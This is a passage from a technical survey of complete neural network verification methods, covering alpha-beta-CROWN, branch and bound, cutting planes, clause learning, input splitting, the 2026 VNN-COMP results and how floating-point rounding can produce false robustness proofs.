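α,β-CROWN tries the fastest methods first. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe three steps:

1. Run PGD from a large number of starting points. If it finds an adversarial example, stop.
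2. Run bound propagation once over the whole perturbation set. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the network is robust.
3. Otherwise, start branch and bound, using the neuron bounds from step 2.

The solver also runs attacks on the parts during branch and bound, since an adversarial example may be easier to find in a smaller region.

### Optimised slopes (α)

CROWN uses a fixed rule to choose the slope, now called α, of each unstable ReLU's lower line. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop adjusting at any time.

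The slopes make no difference in Case B, where the calculation uses only the upper lines. A simpler margin with one input shows the effect:

m(x) = 0.1 − 0.5·x + ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with α·x gives 0.1 + (α − 0.5)·x, whose lowest value is 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −0.4, which proves nothing. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.1, the function's exact lowest value.

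On a deeper network, optimised slopes can give a better bound than the linear program with triangles, because the linear program takes the bounds l and u on each neuron as fixed, while Xu and colleagues improve them at the same time as the final bound.

### Multipliers for case splits (β)

Splitting a ReLU makes it linear in each part but also restricts the inputs. If the solver assumes the ReLU is active, that part contains only inputs with z ≥ 0. A linear program can include this condition as a constraint, whereas plain bound propagation omits it and minimises over the whole box.

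Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the condition by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. Suppose the backward calculation reaches a ReLU whose output h has weight w. The solver replaces w·h as follows:

| State of the ReLU | Replacement for w·h |
|---|---|
| Unstable, w ≥ 0 | w·α·z |
| Unstable, w < 0 | w·u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| Split, active part | w·z − β·z |
| Split, inactive part | β·z |

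In the active part, z is at least 0, so the term −β·z can only lower the result, and the result is still a valid lower bound. The term raises the result where z is negative, but those inputs belong to the other part.

In the one-input example, the margin in the active part is 0.1 + 0.5·x. Its lowest value over the whole interval is −0.4, at x = −1, which is not in the active part. Adding the multiplier gives 0.1 + (0.5 − β)·x, and β = 0.5 raises the bound to 0.1. The same value of β works for the inactive part.

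Here the solver could simply have shortened the interval. In a larger network, however, z depends on many inputs, and the condition z ≥ 0 usually cuts diagonally through the box. The remaining region is not a box, so the simple formula for the lowest value of a linear function does not apply to it. The multipliers let the solver keep using that formula.

Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same splits and the same l and u. Gradient ascent adjusts α and β together, without a linear-programming solver.

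### Why the search is complete

Xu and colleagues proved that bound propagation with slopes alone does not give a complete solver. The one-input example shows why. With a poor slope, the solver has to split the network's only ReLU. Without β, both parts then have a bound of −0.4, and there is no ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear-programming solver when the search got stuck. In their experiments, they did this when the number of unresolved parts reached 12,000.

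The multipliers make these calls unnecessary. The solver discards a part only if a valid bound shows that it contains no adversarial example. If the bound is too loose, the solver splits another of the finitely many ReLUs. Once it has split all the unstable ReLUs, the network is linear on each part and the relaxation adds no error. The best multipliers then give the exact lowest margin on that part. If this margin is negative, the part contains an adversarial example.

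Some splits contradict each other when combined, and the solver must be able to recognise the empty parts they produce. In the example network with ε = 0.4, h1 and h2 cannot both be active, because their inputs sum to 2·x1 − 1, which is at most −0.2. If both splits have the same multiplier β, they add −β·(2·x1 − 1), which is at least 0.2·β, to the bound. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, which proves that the part is empty.

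The argument assumes exact arithmetic and the best multipliers. If gradient ascent stops too early, the bounds are still valid, but the solver may keep a part that it could have discarded with the best multipliers.

### Thousands of parts at once

Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many parts in parallel. In 2020, Xu and colleagues processed 200 to 400 parts at a time. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now process tens of thousands.

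Wang and colleagues compared several solvers on 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Bounds | Rule for choosing splits | Average time | Average number of parts | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Slopes, with occasional linear programs | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Slopes and multipliers | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
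| Slopes and multipliers | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses this estimate to select a few candidates, then computes bounds for the two subproblems each split would create before choosing one.

The solver that uses linear programs processed about 0.4 parts per second, while the one with slopes, multipliers and BaBSR processed more than 2,000. The figures for the two older solvers come from their developers, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap. The solvers in the last two rows compute bounds the same way, and switching the splitting rule from BaBSR to FSB cut both the time and the number of parts by about half. Hardware does not explain that improvement.

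This kind of solver is also useful if it stops early, because the lowest bound among the remaining parts is a valid bound for the whole problem. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, plain CROWN proved 1 percent of 200 images robust. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5 percent, averaging 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite method had proved 43.4 percent and needed more than 20 hours per image. PGD found no adversarial example for 76.5 percent, so at most 6 percent of the images remained undecided.

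### Cutting planes and mixed-integer programming

The bound from α and β still relaxes each unsplit ReLU separately. A cutting plane that links several neurons can remove the need to split, as the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75(1 + x1) did in Case B. α,β-CROWN adds such inequalities to bound propagation by giving each one its own multiplier, much as it does for splits.

It has two main ways of finding them. GCP-CROWN can take cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives them from parts that the search has already ruled out. Suppose the solver has shown that no adversarial example has h1 active, h2 inactive and h3 active. If a1, a2 and a3 are the corresponding 0-or-1 variables, then

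a1 + (1 − a2) + a3 ≤ 2

holds for every adversarial example. This inequality also restricts fractional values of the variables, so it can tighten the relaxation in other parts of the search.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the same hardware. On OVAL22, a set of 30 difficult CIFAR-10 queries, β-CROWN proved 20 and BICCOS proved 25. The improvement was smaller on larger networks. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark with 200 queries, the number proved rose only from 119 to 121.

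For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also switch to mixed-integer programming. Ladner and colleagues report that it then uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with neuron bounds from optimised slopes. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods differently for small MNIST networks, spending 80 percent of the available time on mixed-integer programs that tightened the neuron bounds and the rest on branch and bound. On a network labelled 5 × 100, this proved 69.9 percent of images robust, compared with 51 percent for the best of the relaxations that link several neurons.

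### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

When ordinary branch and bound finds a contradiction in one part of the search space, it discards only that part. NeuralSAT, which Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen develop at George Mason University, also uses the contradiction to rule out other parts. Ladner and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as combining bound-based reasoning about the network with conflict-driven clause learning, the standard search method of satisfiability solvers.

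Each unstable ReLU corresponds to a true-or-false variable that records whether it is active. The search repeats these steps:

1. Choose a ReLU and assume that it is active or inactive.
2. Derive the state of other ReLUs from the clauses learned so far.
3. Compute bounds for the resulting part of the problem.
4. If the bounds rule out an adversarial example, identify a set of assumptions that caused the contradiction and record a clause that forbids this combination.
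5. Return to an earlier assumption that the new clause affects.

In Case B, for example, the bounds rule out an adversarial example with both h1 and h2 inactive, so the solver records the clause "h1 or h2 is active". While h1 is inactive, this clause forces h2 to be active, but the bounds rule out that combination too. Therefore, h1 must be active in any adversarial example.

With only two ReLUs, this saves no work. But suppose the solver has made 40 assumptions and only three of them caused the contradiction. A clause with those three rules out every part of the search where they occur together, whatever the other 37 ReLUs do. If the solver cannot identify which assumptions caused the contradiction, the clause has to include all 40 and rules out only the part of the search it has just examined.

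Reluplex and Planet also analysed conflicts, and Elsaleh and colleagues' version of Marabou carries conflicts from one query to the next. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with current bound propagation methods on a graphics processor. Its developers say that, unlike many other verifiers, it does not need tuning for each benchmark.

### Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs

A solver can also divide the perturbation set, usually by cutting a box in half along one input. Each half is also a box, so bound propagation works without multipliers. The neurons' ranges become narrower, which tightens the relaxation and makes more ReLUs stable.

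The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the input box. Li and colleagues describe another rule, which uses the linear lower bound w·x + c that CROWN has already computed. It cuts the input with the largest product of |wi| and side length, because that input changes the bound most across the box.

In Case B, the initial linear bound is −0.3 − 0.25·x1, so this rule always cuts x1 first. It needs three cuts to prove robustness:

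| Range of x1 | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.55 | cut at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.367 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −0.3 | cut at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 | cut at 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.186 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.033 | proved |

The longest-side rule would need four cuts. The choice of which input to cut matters more on real networks. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues reduced the number of parts by a factor of ten when they used fast bounds to choose the input instead of cutting the longest side. Splitting inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference by itself.

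Input splitting works best when the network has few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, and many control problems have between two and six. With 784 pixels of equal influence, halving one pixel's range narrows a first-layer neuron's range by less than 0.1 percent, and halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. Solvers therefore usually split ReLUs for image classifiers. PyRAT, another verifier in the 2026 competition, splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both.

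Input splitting also works for functions other than ReLUs. A smooth function never becomes exactly linear, but its relaxation improves as the box shrinks. However, if the lowest margin is exactly zero, the bounds may approach zero forever without deciding the query.

### Clip-and-Verify

When bound propagation can't prove robustness for a whole box, it has often still proved it for some of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues remove those inputs from the box, which is called clipping. In Case B, the bound for x1 between 0 and 1 is 0.2 − 0.5·x1. This is positive for x1 below 0.4, so the solver only has to consider values from 0.4 to 1. Computing the bound again on this smaller box proves robustness up to about 0.776, and a third calculation proves the rest. Here clipping alone replaces the last two of the three cuts in the table, but Clip-and-Verify alternates clipping with further cuts.

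The method also works with ReLU splits. If h1 is active in the example network, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least −0.5, and the solver can shrink the box to these bounds.

This solves a practical problem with β-CROWN. In theory, β-CROWN can optimise the bounds on every neuron after each split, but large networks have too many neurons, so solvers keep most of the neuron bounds from the start of the search and optimise only the final bound. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, rerunning bound propagation can take 10 seconds per part, while evaluating the stored linear bounds on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

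The method has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains the remaining inputs, as in these examples. Complete clipping keeps the exact linear condition and uses it to tighten the bounds of selected neurons. With one condition, the solver only needs to find the best value of one multiplier, which it can do by sorting at most n candidate values for n inputs. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, even when Gurobi stopped after ten iterations.

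Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three benchmarks with input splitting. The times are totals for the queries that each version proved:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (LSNC) | 142.3 million parts, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million parts, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
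| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million parts, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of parts by 96 percent on the first benchmark, but total time fell by only 27 percent because each part took longer. On NN4Sys, the extra work outweighed the savings, so total time rose by 80 percent.

Complete clipping was most useful on very hard problems. One query about the stability of a drone controller was still unsolved after three days without clipping. Relaxed clipping solved it in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. When the region of starting states was larger, complete clipping took 29 hours, and the solver timed out both with relaxed clipping and without clipping.

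The gains on image classifiers, where the solver splits ReLUs, were smaller. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proved queries from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. Each benchmark has 200 queries, of which at most 168 are provable for CIFAR-100 and at most 157 for TinyImageNet.

### Lookahead branching and skipped splits

A poor split near the start of the search can double much of the work that follows. FSB tries out each candidate split but looks only one step ahead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the split that would come next, but only near the top of the search tree, where a good choice saves the most work. After that, it returns to the usual rule.

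The method favours splits that help in both halves. In Marabou, if a split settles p further ReLUs in one half and q in the other, its score is

p·q/(p + q + 1).

Settling nine ReLUs in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while settling five in each scores about 2.3. The higher score for the even split makes sense because the solver has to finish both halves to prove robustness. The simulation can also settle ReLUs permanently, because a ReLU that is active in both halves of a simulated split must be active in the whole part.

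Lookahead's largest gain was in Marabou on a benchmark about neural activation patterns, where it raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235, an increase of 57 percent. With other settings, Marabou solved as few as 36. On four MNIST networks, the change ranged from three fewer solved queries to eleven more, out of 500 per network.

The gain was smaller but more consistent in α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB. On six image benchmarks, the average speed-up was 15 to 24 percent for queries that required branch and bound. Lookahead helped solve only two more queries in total. It can also slow down easy queries. In Marabou, it increased the time for one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

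*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, BMiner, that saves time by skipping some bound calculations. Most splits raise the bound, so a series of splits usually leads from unresolved parts to ones the solver can discard. BMiner makes several splits at once, increasing the number until the bound becomes positive. It then uses binary search to find the earliest split at which the solver could have discarded the part, because each step back doubles the number of activation patterns that the solver can rule out together.

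Because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes, a split can occasionally lower the bound, which could mislead this search. But when Ren and colleagues examined its search trees for five networks, the bound held steady or rose in at least 96.6 percent of steps. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries, BMiner reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 percent.

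## How the methods compare in speed and network size

Two early comparisons of Reluplex with mixed-integer programming seem to contradict each other. In 2017, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex and the commercial solver Gurobi on eight queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds, while Gurobi solved three. But Tjeng and colleagues report that their mixed-integer solver, which also uses Gurobi, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

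The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Katz and colleagues | Tjeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs | MNIST classifiers, 784 inputs and 20 ReLUs per hidden layer |
| Task | Find an input that raises one output to a given value | Find the closest adversarial example for a chosen wrong class |
| Bounds in the mixed-integer program | One very large constant for all ReLUs | Separate lower and upper bounds for each ReLU |
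| Reluplex's times | Measured in the same experiment | Taken from an earlier paper |

The bounds probably matter most. The program that Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi had two 0-or-1 variables for each ReLU, one for "active" and one for "inactive", and used the same constant M in all the constraints. Suppose M is 10,000 and a ReLU's input is 1, so its correct output is also 1. When the solver lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, the linear program allows any output from 0 to about 5,000. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with separate bounds of −2.5 and 1.5 as for h1 in the example network, allows only outputs between 1 and 1.31 for the same input.

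A relaxation as loose as the first one rules out very little until the solver has fixed the state of most ReLUs. This fits what Katz and colleagues saw in Gurobi's logs. Gurobi took about a second on queries it could solve without case splits, faster than Reluplex, but ran out of time whenever it had to split.

Loose bounds can slow a mixed-integer solver by more than the reported speed gap. Tjeng and colleagues' solver ran about 1,300 times slower on a convolutional network when it used symmetric bounds, even though those bounds were set separately for each neuron and so were tighter than a single large constant.

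The tasks also favoured different solvers. All eight queries in the 2017 experiment had solutions, so it did not compare how fast the solvers prove that none exists. Finding a minimum distortion requires proving that no solution exists at any smaller distance. A mixed-integer solver can minimise the distance in one run, whereas Reluplex answers only yes-or-no queries, so it needs a binary search.

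Tjeng and colleagues ran their own solver on a machine with eight processor cores, but took Reluplex's times from other researchers, who had used a single core. The extra cores might explain a difference in speed of about eight times, but not 100 times. Neither experiment ran Reluplex and a tightly encoded mixed-integer program on the same machine, so the results do not show which search method is inherently faster.

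Katz and colleagues also tested four general-purpose SMT solvers on the eight queries. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Part of Reluplex's advantage over these solvers therefore came from giving up exact arithmetic.

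### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP avoids some of these problems by running all tools on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, teams could choose from three cloud machines. Ten of the 13 tools ran on one with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three ran on one with 64 cores and no graphics processor.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. Many concerned adversarial perturbations, and others concerned controllers, power grids or database systems. A tool solves a query by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per query for sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for a large image classifier.

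On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so the highest possible total is 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the first five places:

| Tool | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
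| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

A tool that took 100 seconds scored the same as one that took one second, as long as both met the time limit.

The totals also depend on how many benchmarks a tool entered. Bright, from the University of Kent, came seventh with 1,000.5 points, but it supports only certain ReLU networks and entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, PyRAT scored about 995 points, slightly fewer than Bright. NeuralSAT's total was lower because penalties for wrong answers left it with a score of zero on two benchmarks.

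Vibecheck came close to first place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote most of it. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 benchmarks, scored higher on two and lower on nine. It fell furthest behind on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

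Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not take part in the 2026 competition, although its developers contributed one of the benchmarks. The results therefore do not show how it compares with the current leaders.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2025 main track had only 16 benchmarks, so a tool's totals from the two years do not show how much it improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

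### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu queries allow a comparison over a longer period, because the competition still uses the ten properties from 2017. It now checks the first four on all 45 networks, which gives 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all of them, proving the property in 139 queries and finding counterexamples in 47.

Even if every query had used its full time limit, the whole benchmark would have taken six hours. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days to finish 166 queries and timed out on five others. The first 45 queries in the 2026 results all ended in proofs, and PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each, excluding its 7.5-second startup time.

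Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, but graphics processors can't account for all of it, since the tool nnenum also proved all 139 true properties within the time limit on the machine without one.

### What case splits add

SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, shows how much a solver can do without case splits. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and finally CROWN with optimised slopes. If none of these settles the query, it answers "unknown". α,β-CROWN uses similar first steps but continues with branch and bound:

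| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 / 38 | 0 / 139 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 0 / 45 | 11 / 14 |

SuperSimple found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but far fewer proofs. On the 15 benchmarks where it solved at least one query and gave no wrong answers, SuperSimple found 973 counterexamples and 513 proofs, compared with 1,037 and 1,557 for α,β-CROWN. The sentence classifiers account for 662 of SuperSimple's counterexamples. Excluding them, it found 311 counterexamples and 352 proofs, compared with 375 and 1,139 for α,β-CROWN.

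Most of the missing counterexamples come from SoundnessBench, which was built to hide them from gradient attacks. But PGD missed nine of 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, whose networks were not designed to resist it.

The zero proofs on CIFAR-100 exaggerate the benefit of case splits. The benchmark's designers had removed every query that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple's first proof method had almost no chance of succeeding. Optimised slopes could still have proved some of the remaining queries, but SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time, since it had 100 seconds per query and the networks have at least 17 convolutional layers. The published results do not separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. TinyImageNet has the same problem because its designers filtered the queries in a similar way.

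ACAS Xu is a better benchmark for measuring what case splits add. SuperSimple proved only 54 of its 139 true properties, and the lack of a graphics processor should matter little on such small networks. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple missed only one proof. Case splits add little on a benchmark like that because bound propagation already settles nearly everything.

### Queries that still time out

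Even the best solver, α,β-CROWN, timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries about Kaulen's six provably robust image classifiers. Adding the timeouts to the images proved robust gives the highest possible share of robust images for each network:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range for robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
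| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Narrower | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Narrower | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Narrower | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

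In all three pairs, the ranges for the narrower and wider networks overlap, so these results do not determine which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the narrower CIFAR-10 network's proved robustness is almost 6 percentage points higher, but there were enough timeouts that the wider network could be more robust.

Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN solved 38 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

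### Network size is a poor guide to difficulty

Complete solvers can handle some very large networks while failing on much smaller ones. α,β-CROWN had these results in the 2026 competition:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
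| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, which classifies ImageNet photographs, is the largest network in the table, but its queries vary greatly in difficulty, from those that allow only one pixel to change to those that allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The lattice networks and image generators have few inputs, so a solver can divide the input region instead of splitting on ReLUs.

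The number of ReLUs is not a reliable guide either, since only the unstable ones need case splits.

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, creates harder test cases by rewriting a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable but its outputs stay the same. This makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it is true.

The difficulty of a query depends on the size of the margin as well as the number of unstable ReLUs. In Case B of the example network, b is 0.2 and the first linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.55, so the solver has to do more work. If b were 0.8, the same two ReLUs would be unstable, but the bound would be 0.05, which would prove robustness at once. Queries whose lowest margin is close to zero need the tightest bounds and usually the most splits.

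### Combining solvers

Different solvers can succeed on different queries, so running two may settle more than running either alone. One 2026 benchmark has 62 queries about networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. SobolBox, which searches by sampling and optimisation without using the network's internals, found all 17, so the two together would have solved the whole benchmark.

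Two verifiers can complement each other in the same way. On 50 queries derived from ACAS Xu in the competition's smaller extended track, PyRAT proved 40 properties and found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found four counterexamples. Running both would have solved at least 44 queries.

Running times also vary from query to query. On the first ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and PyRAT 2.06 seconds. On the eighteenth, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT 1.93. Someone running both in parallel could stop as soon as either finished, but would need two machines.

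Adding a second solver helps the strongest solver, α,β-CROWN, less than it helps weaker ones. α,β-CROWN already combines several methods, and it achieved the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 main benchmarks. A second solver can still help occasionally. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 139 properties, but Vibecheck found one more counterexample.

### The distance to language models

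These networks are far smaller than current language models, some of which have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. VGG16 also has a simpler structure, so the difference is greater than the parameter counts alone indicate.

Language models are usually transformers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another, while ReLU networks only add such values with fixed weights. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters; a trillion-parameter model has about 13 million times as many. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 queries at ε = 1/255, within 100 seconds each. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose false proofs because the designers had removed queries with known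 adversarial examples.

In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into a vector. The solvers then verify only a small classifier with 128 ReLUs, not Sentence-BERT itself. A proof about this classifier does not establish how Sentence-BERT would represent a new rewording.

### Methods side by side

The costs in this table come from different networks and machines, so they indicate only rough orders of magnitude:

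| Method | Guarantee | Cost per query | Largest network reported | What breaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method and PGD | Adversarial examples are real; no proofs | One forward and one backward pass per step, often up to 1,000 steps | ImageNet classifiers | Unlucky starting points or masked gradients |
| Linear program for one activation pattern | Adversarial examples are real; no proof for other patterns | About 1.5 seconds for an MNIST image | 23-layer CIFAR-10 classifier | Adversarial examples in other patterns |
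| Relaxation without case splits | Proofs are valid; may answer "unknown" | Up to about a minute with bound propagation; much longer with full linear programs | At least 1.7 million parameters (SuperSimple) | Bounds become too loose as depth or ε grows |
| Mixed-integer programming | Complete | 3.5 to 312 seconds on average for MNIST | 107,496 ReLUs, over 98 percent of them stable | Loose bounds and many unstable ReLUs |
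| Reluplex and Marabou | Complete | One second to two days for Reluplex | 300 ReLUs for Reluplex, 5,196 for Marabou | Too many case splits |
| Branch and bound with bound propagation | Complete | About two seconds for many ACAS Xu queries; over 1,000 seconds for hard image queries | 138 million parameters | Many inputs and unstable ReLUs, with a margin close to zero |

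## When a complete solver gives a wrong answer

A complete solver's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but most solvers and networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Rounding can make a solver give a wrong answer about a network. Even a proof that is correct in real arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs, because the network also rounds its results. Solvers can also have bugs.

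### How rounding reverses a verdict

Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Between 1 and 2, these numbers are spaced about 0.00000012 apart, so adding 0.00000005 to 1.5 gives 1.5.

Suppose that in the example network, four constants of 0.00000005 replace b in the correct class's score, and the other class's score gains a constant of 0.00000012. In real arithmetic this is the same as setting b to 0.00000008. The lowest margin on the square is then positive, so the network is robust. But at the corner (1, 1), the computed margin depends on the order of the additions:

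| Calculation | Correct class | Other class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.50000020 | 1.50000012 | 0.00000008 |
| Single precision, four constants added together first | 1.50000024 | 1.50000012 | 0.00000012 |
| Single precision, constants added to 1.5 one at a time | 1.50000000 | 1.50000012 | −0.00000012 |

With the last order, the network misclassifies the corner, although a solver that reasons in real arithmetic correctly returns UNSAT.

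Mixed-integer solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, and large constants in the encoding magnify the effect. Suppose a solver accepts 0.000001 as 0 for a ReLU's binary variable a, and the ReLU's upper constant is 10,000. The inequality h ≤ 10,000·a then allows an "inactive" ReLU to output 0.01, which could make a small positive margin negative. Running the network on the input the solver returns exposes this kind of false adversarial example. Rounding can also make the solver discard a part of the search that contains a real adversarial example, which is worse because there is then no input to check.

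In Reluplex, rounding errors can build up because each pivot rewrites the equations that earlier pivots produced. After every 5,000 pivots, Katz and colleagues' program measured the error against the original equations and, if it exceeded 10^−6, restored the tableau from them. Katz and colleagues say that this safeguard does not guarantee soundness. An error can affect a decision between two checks, and an error below the threshold can still matter if the margin is smaller than the error.

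### Misclassified inputs in regions declared robust

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures systematically. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They darkened test images until the solver's result was about to change from robust to vulnerable. They then searched the regions that the solver still certified as robust for inputs that the network misclassified when run.

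They used 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the convolutional layers, which made 320 cases. They found misclassified inputs in 82:

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
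| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often.

Jia and Rinard chose images close to the point where the verdict changes, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are false. The largest margin they overcame was 0.00032. In some cases their method failed only because the solver ran out of time, so it could have missed further errors.

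Looser bounds give some protection against false proofs. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's architecture and weights, they obtained false proofs from CROWN too. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to vet networks from untrusted sources.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether loose bounds absorb rounding errors in another incomplete method. That method calculates a limit on how fast the margin can change with Euclidean distance, and certifies an input if its margin is larger than that limit times ε. Murray used a certifier that had a formal correctness proof and calculated in exact fractions, so the only rounding came from the network itself.

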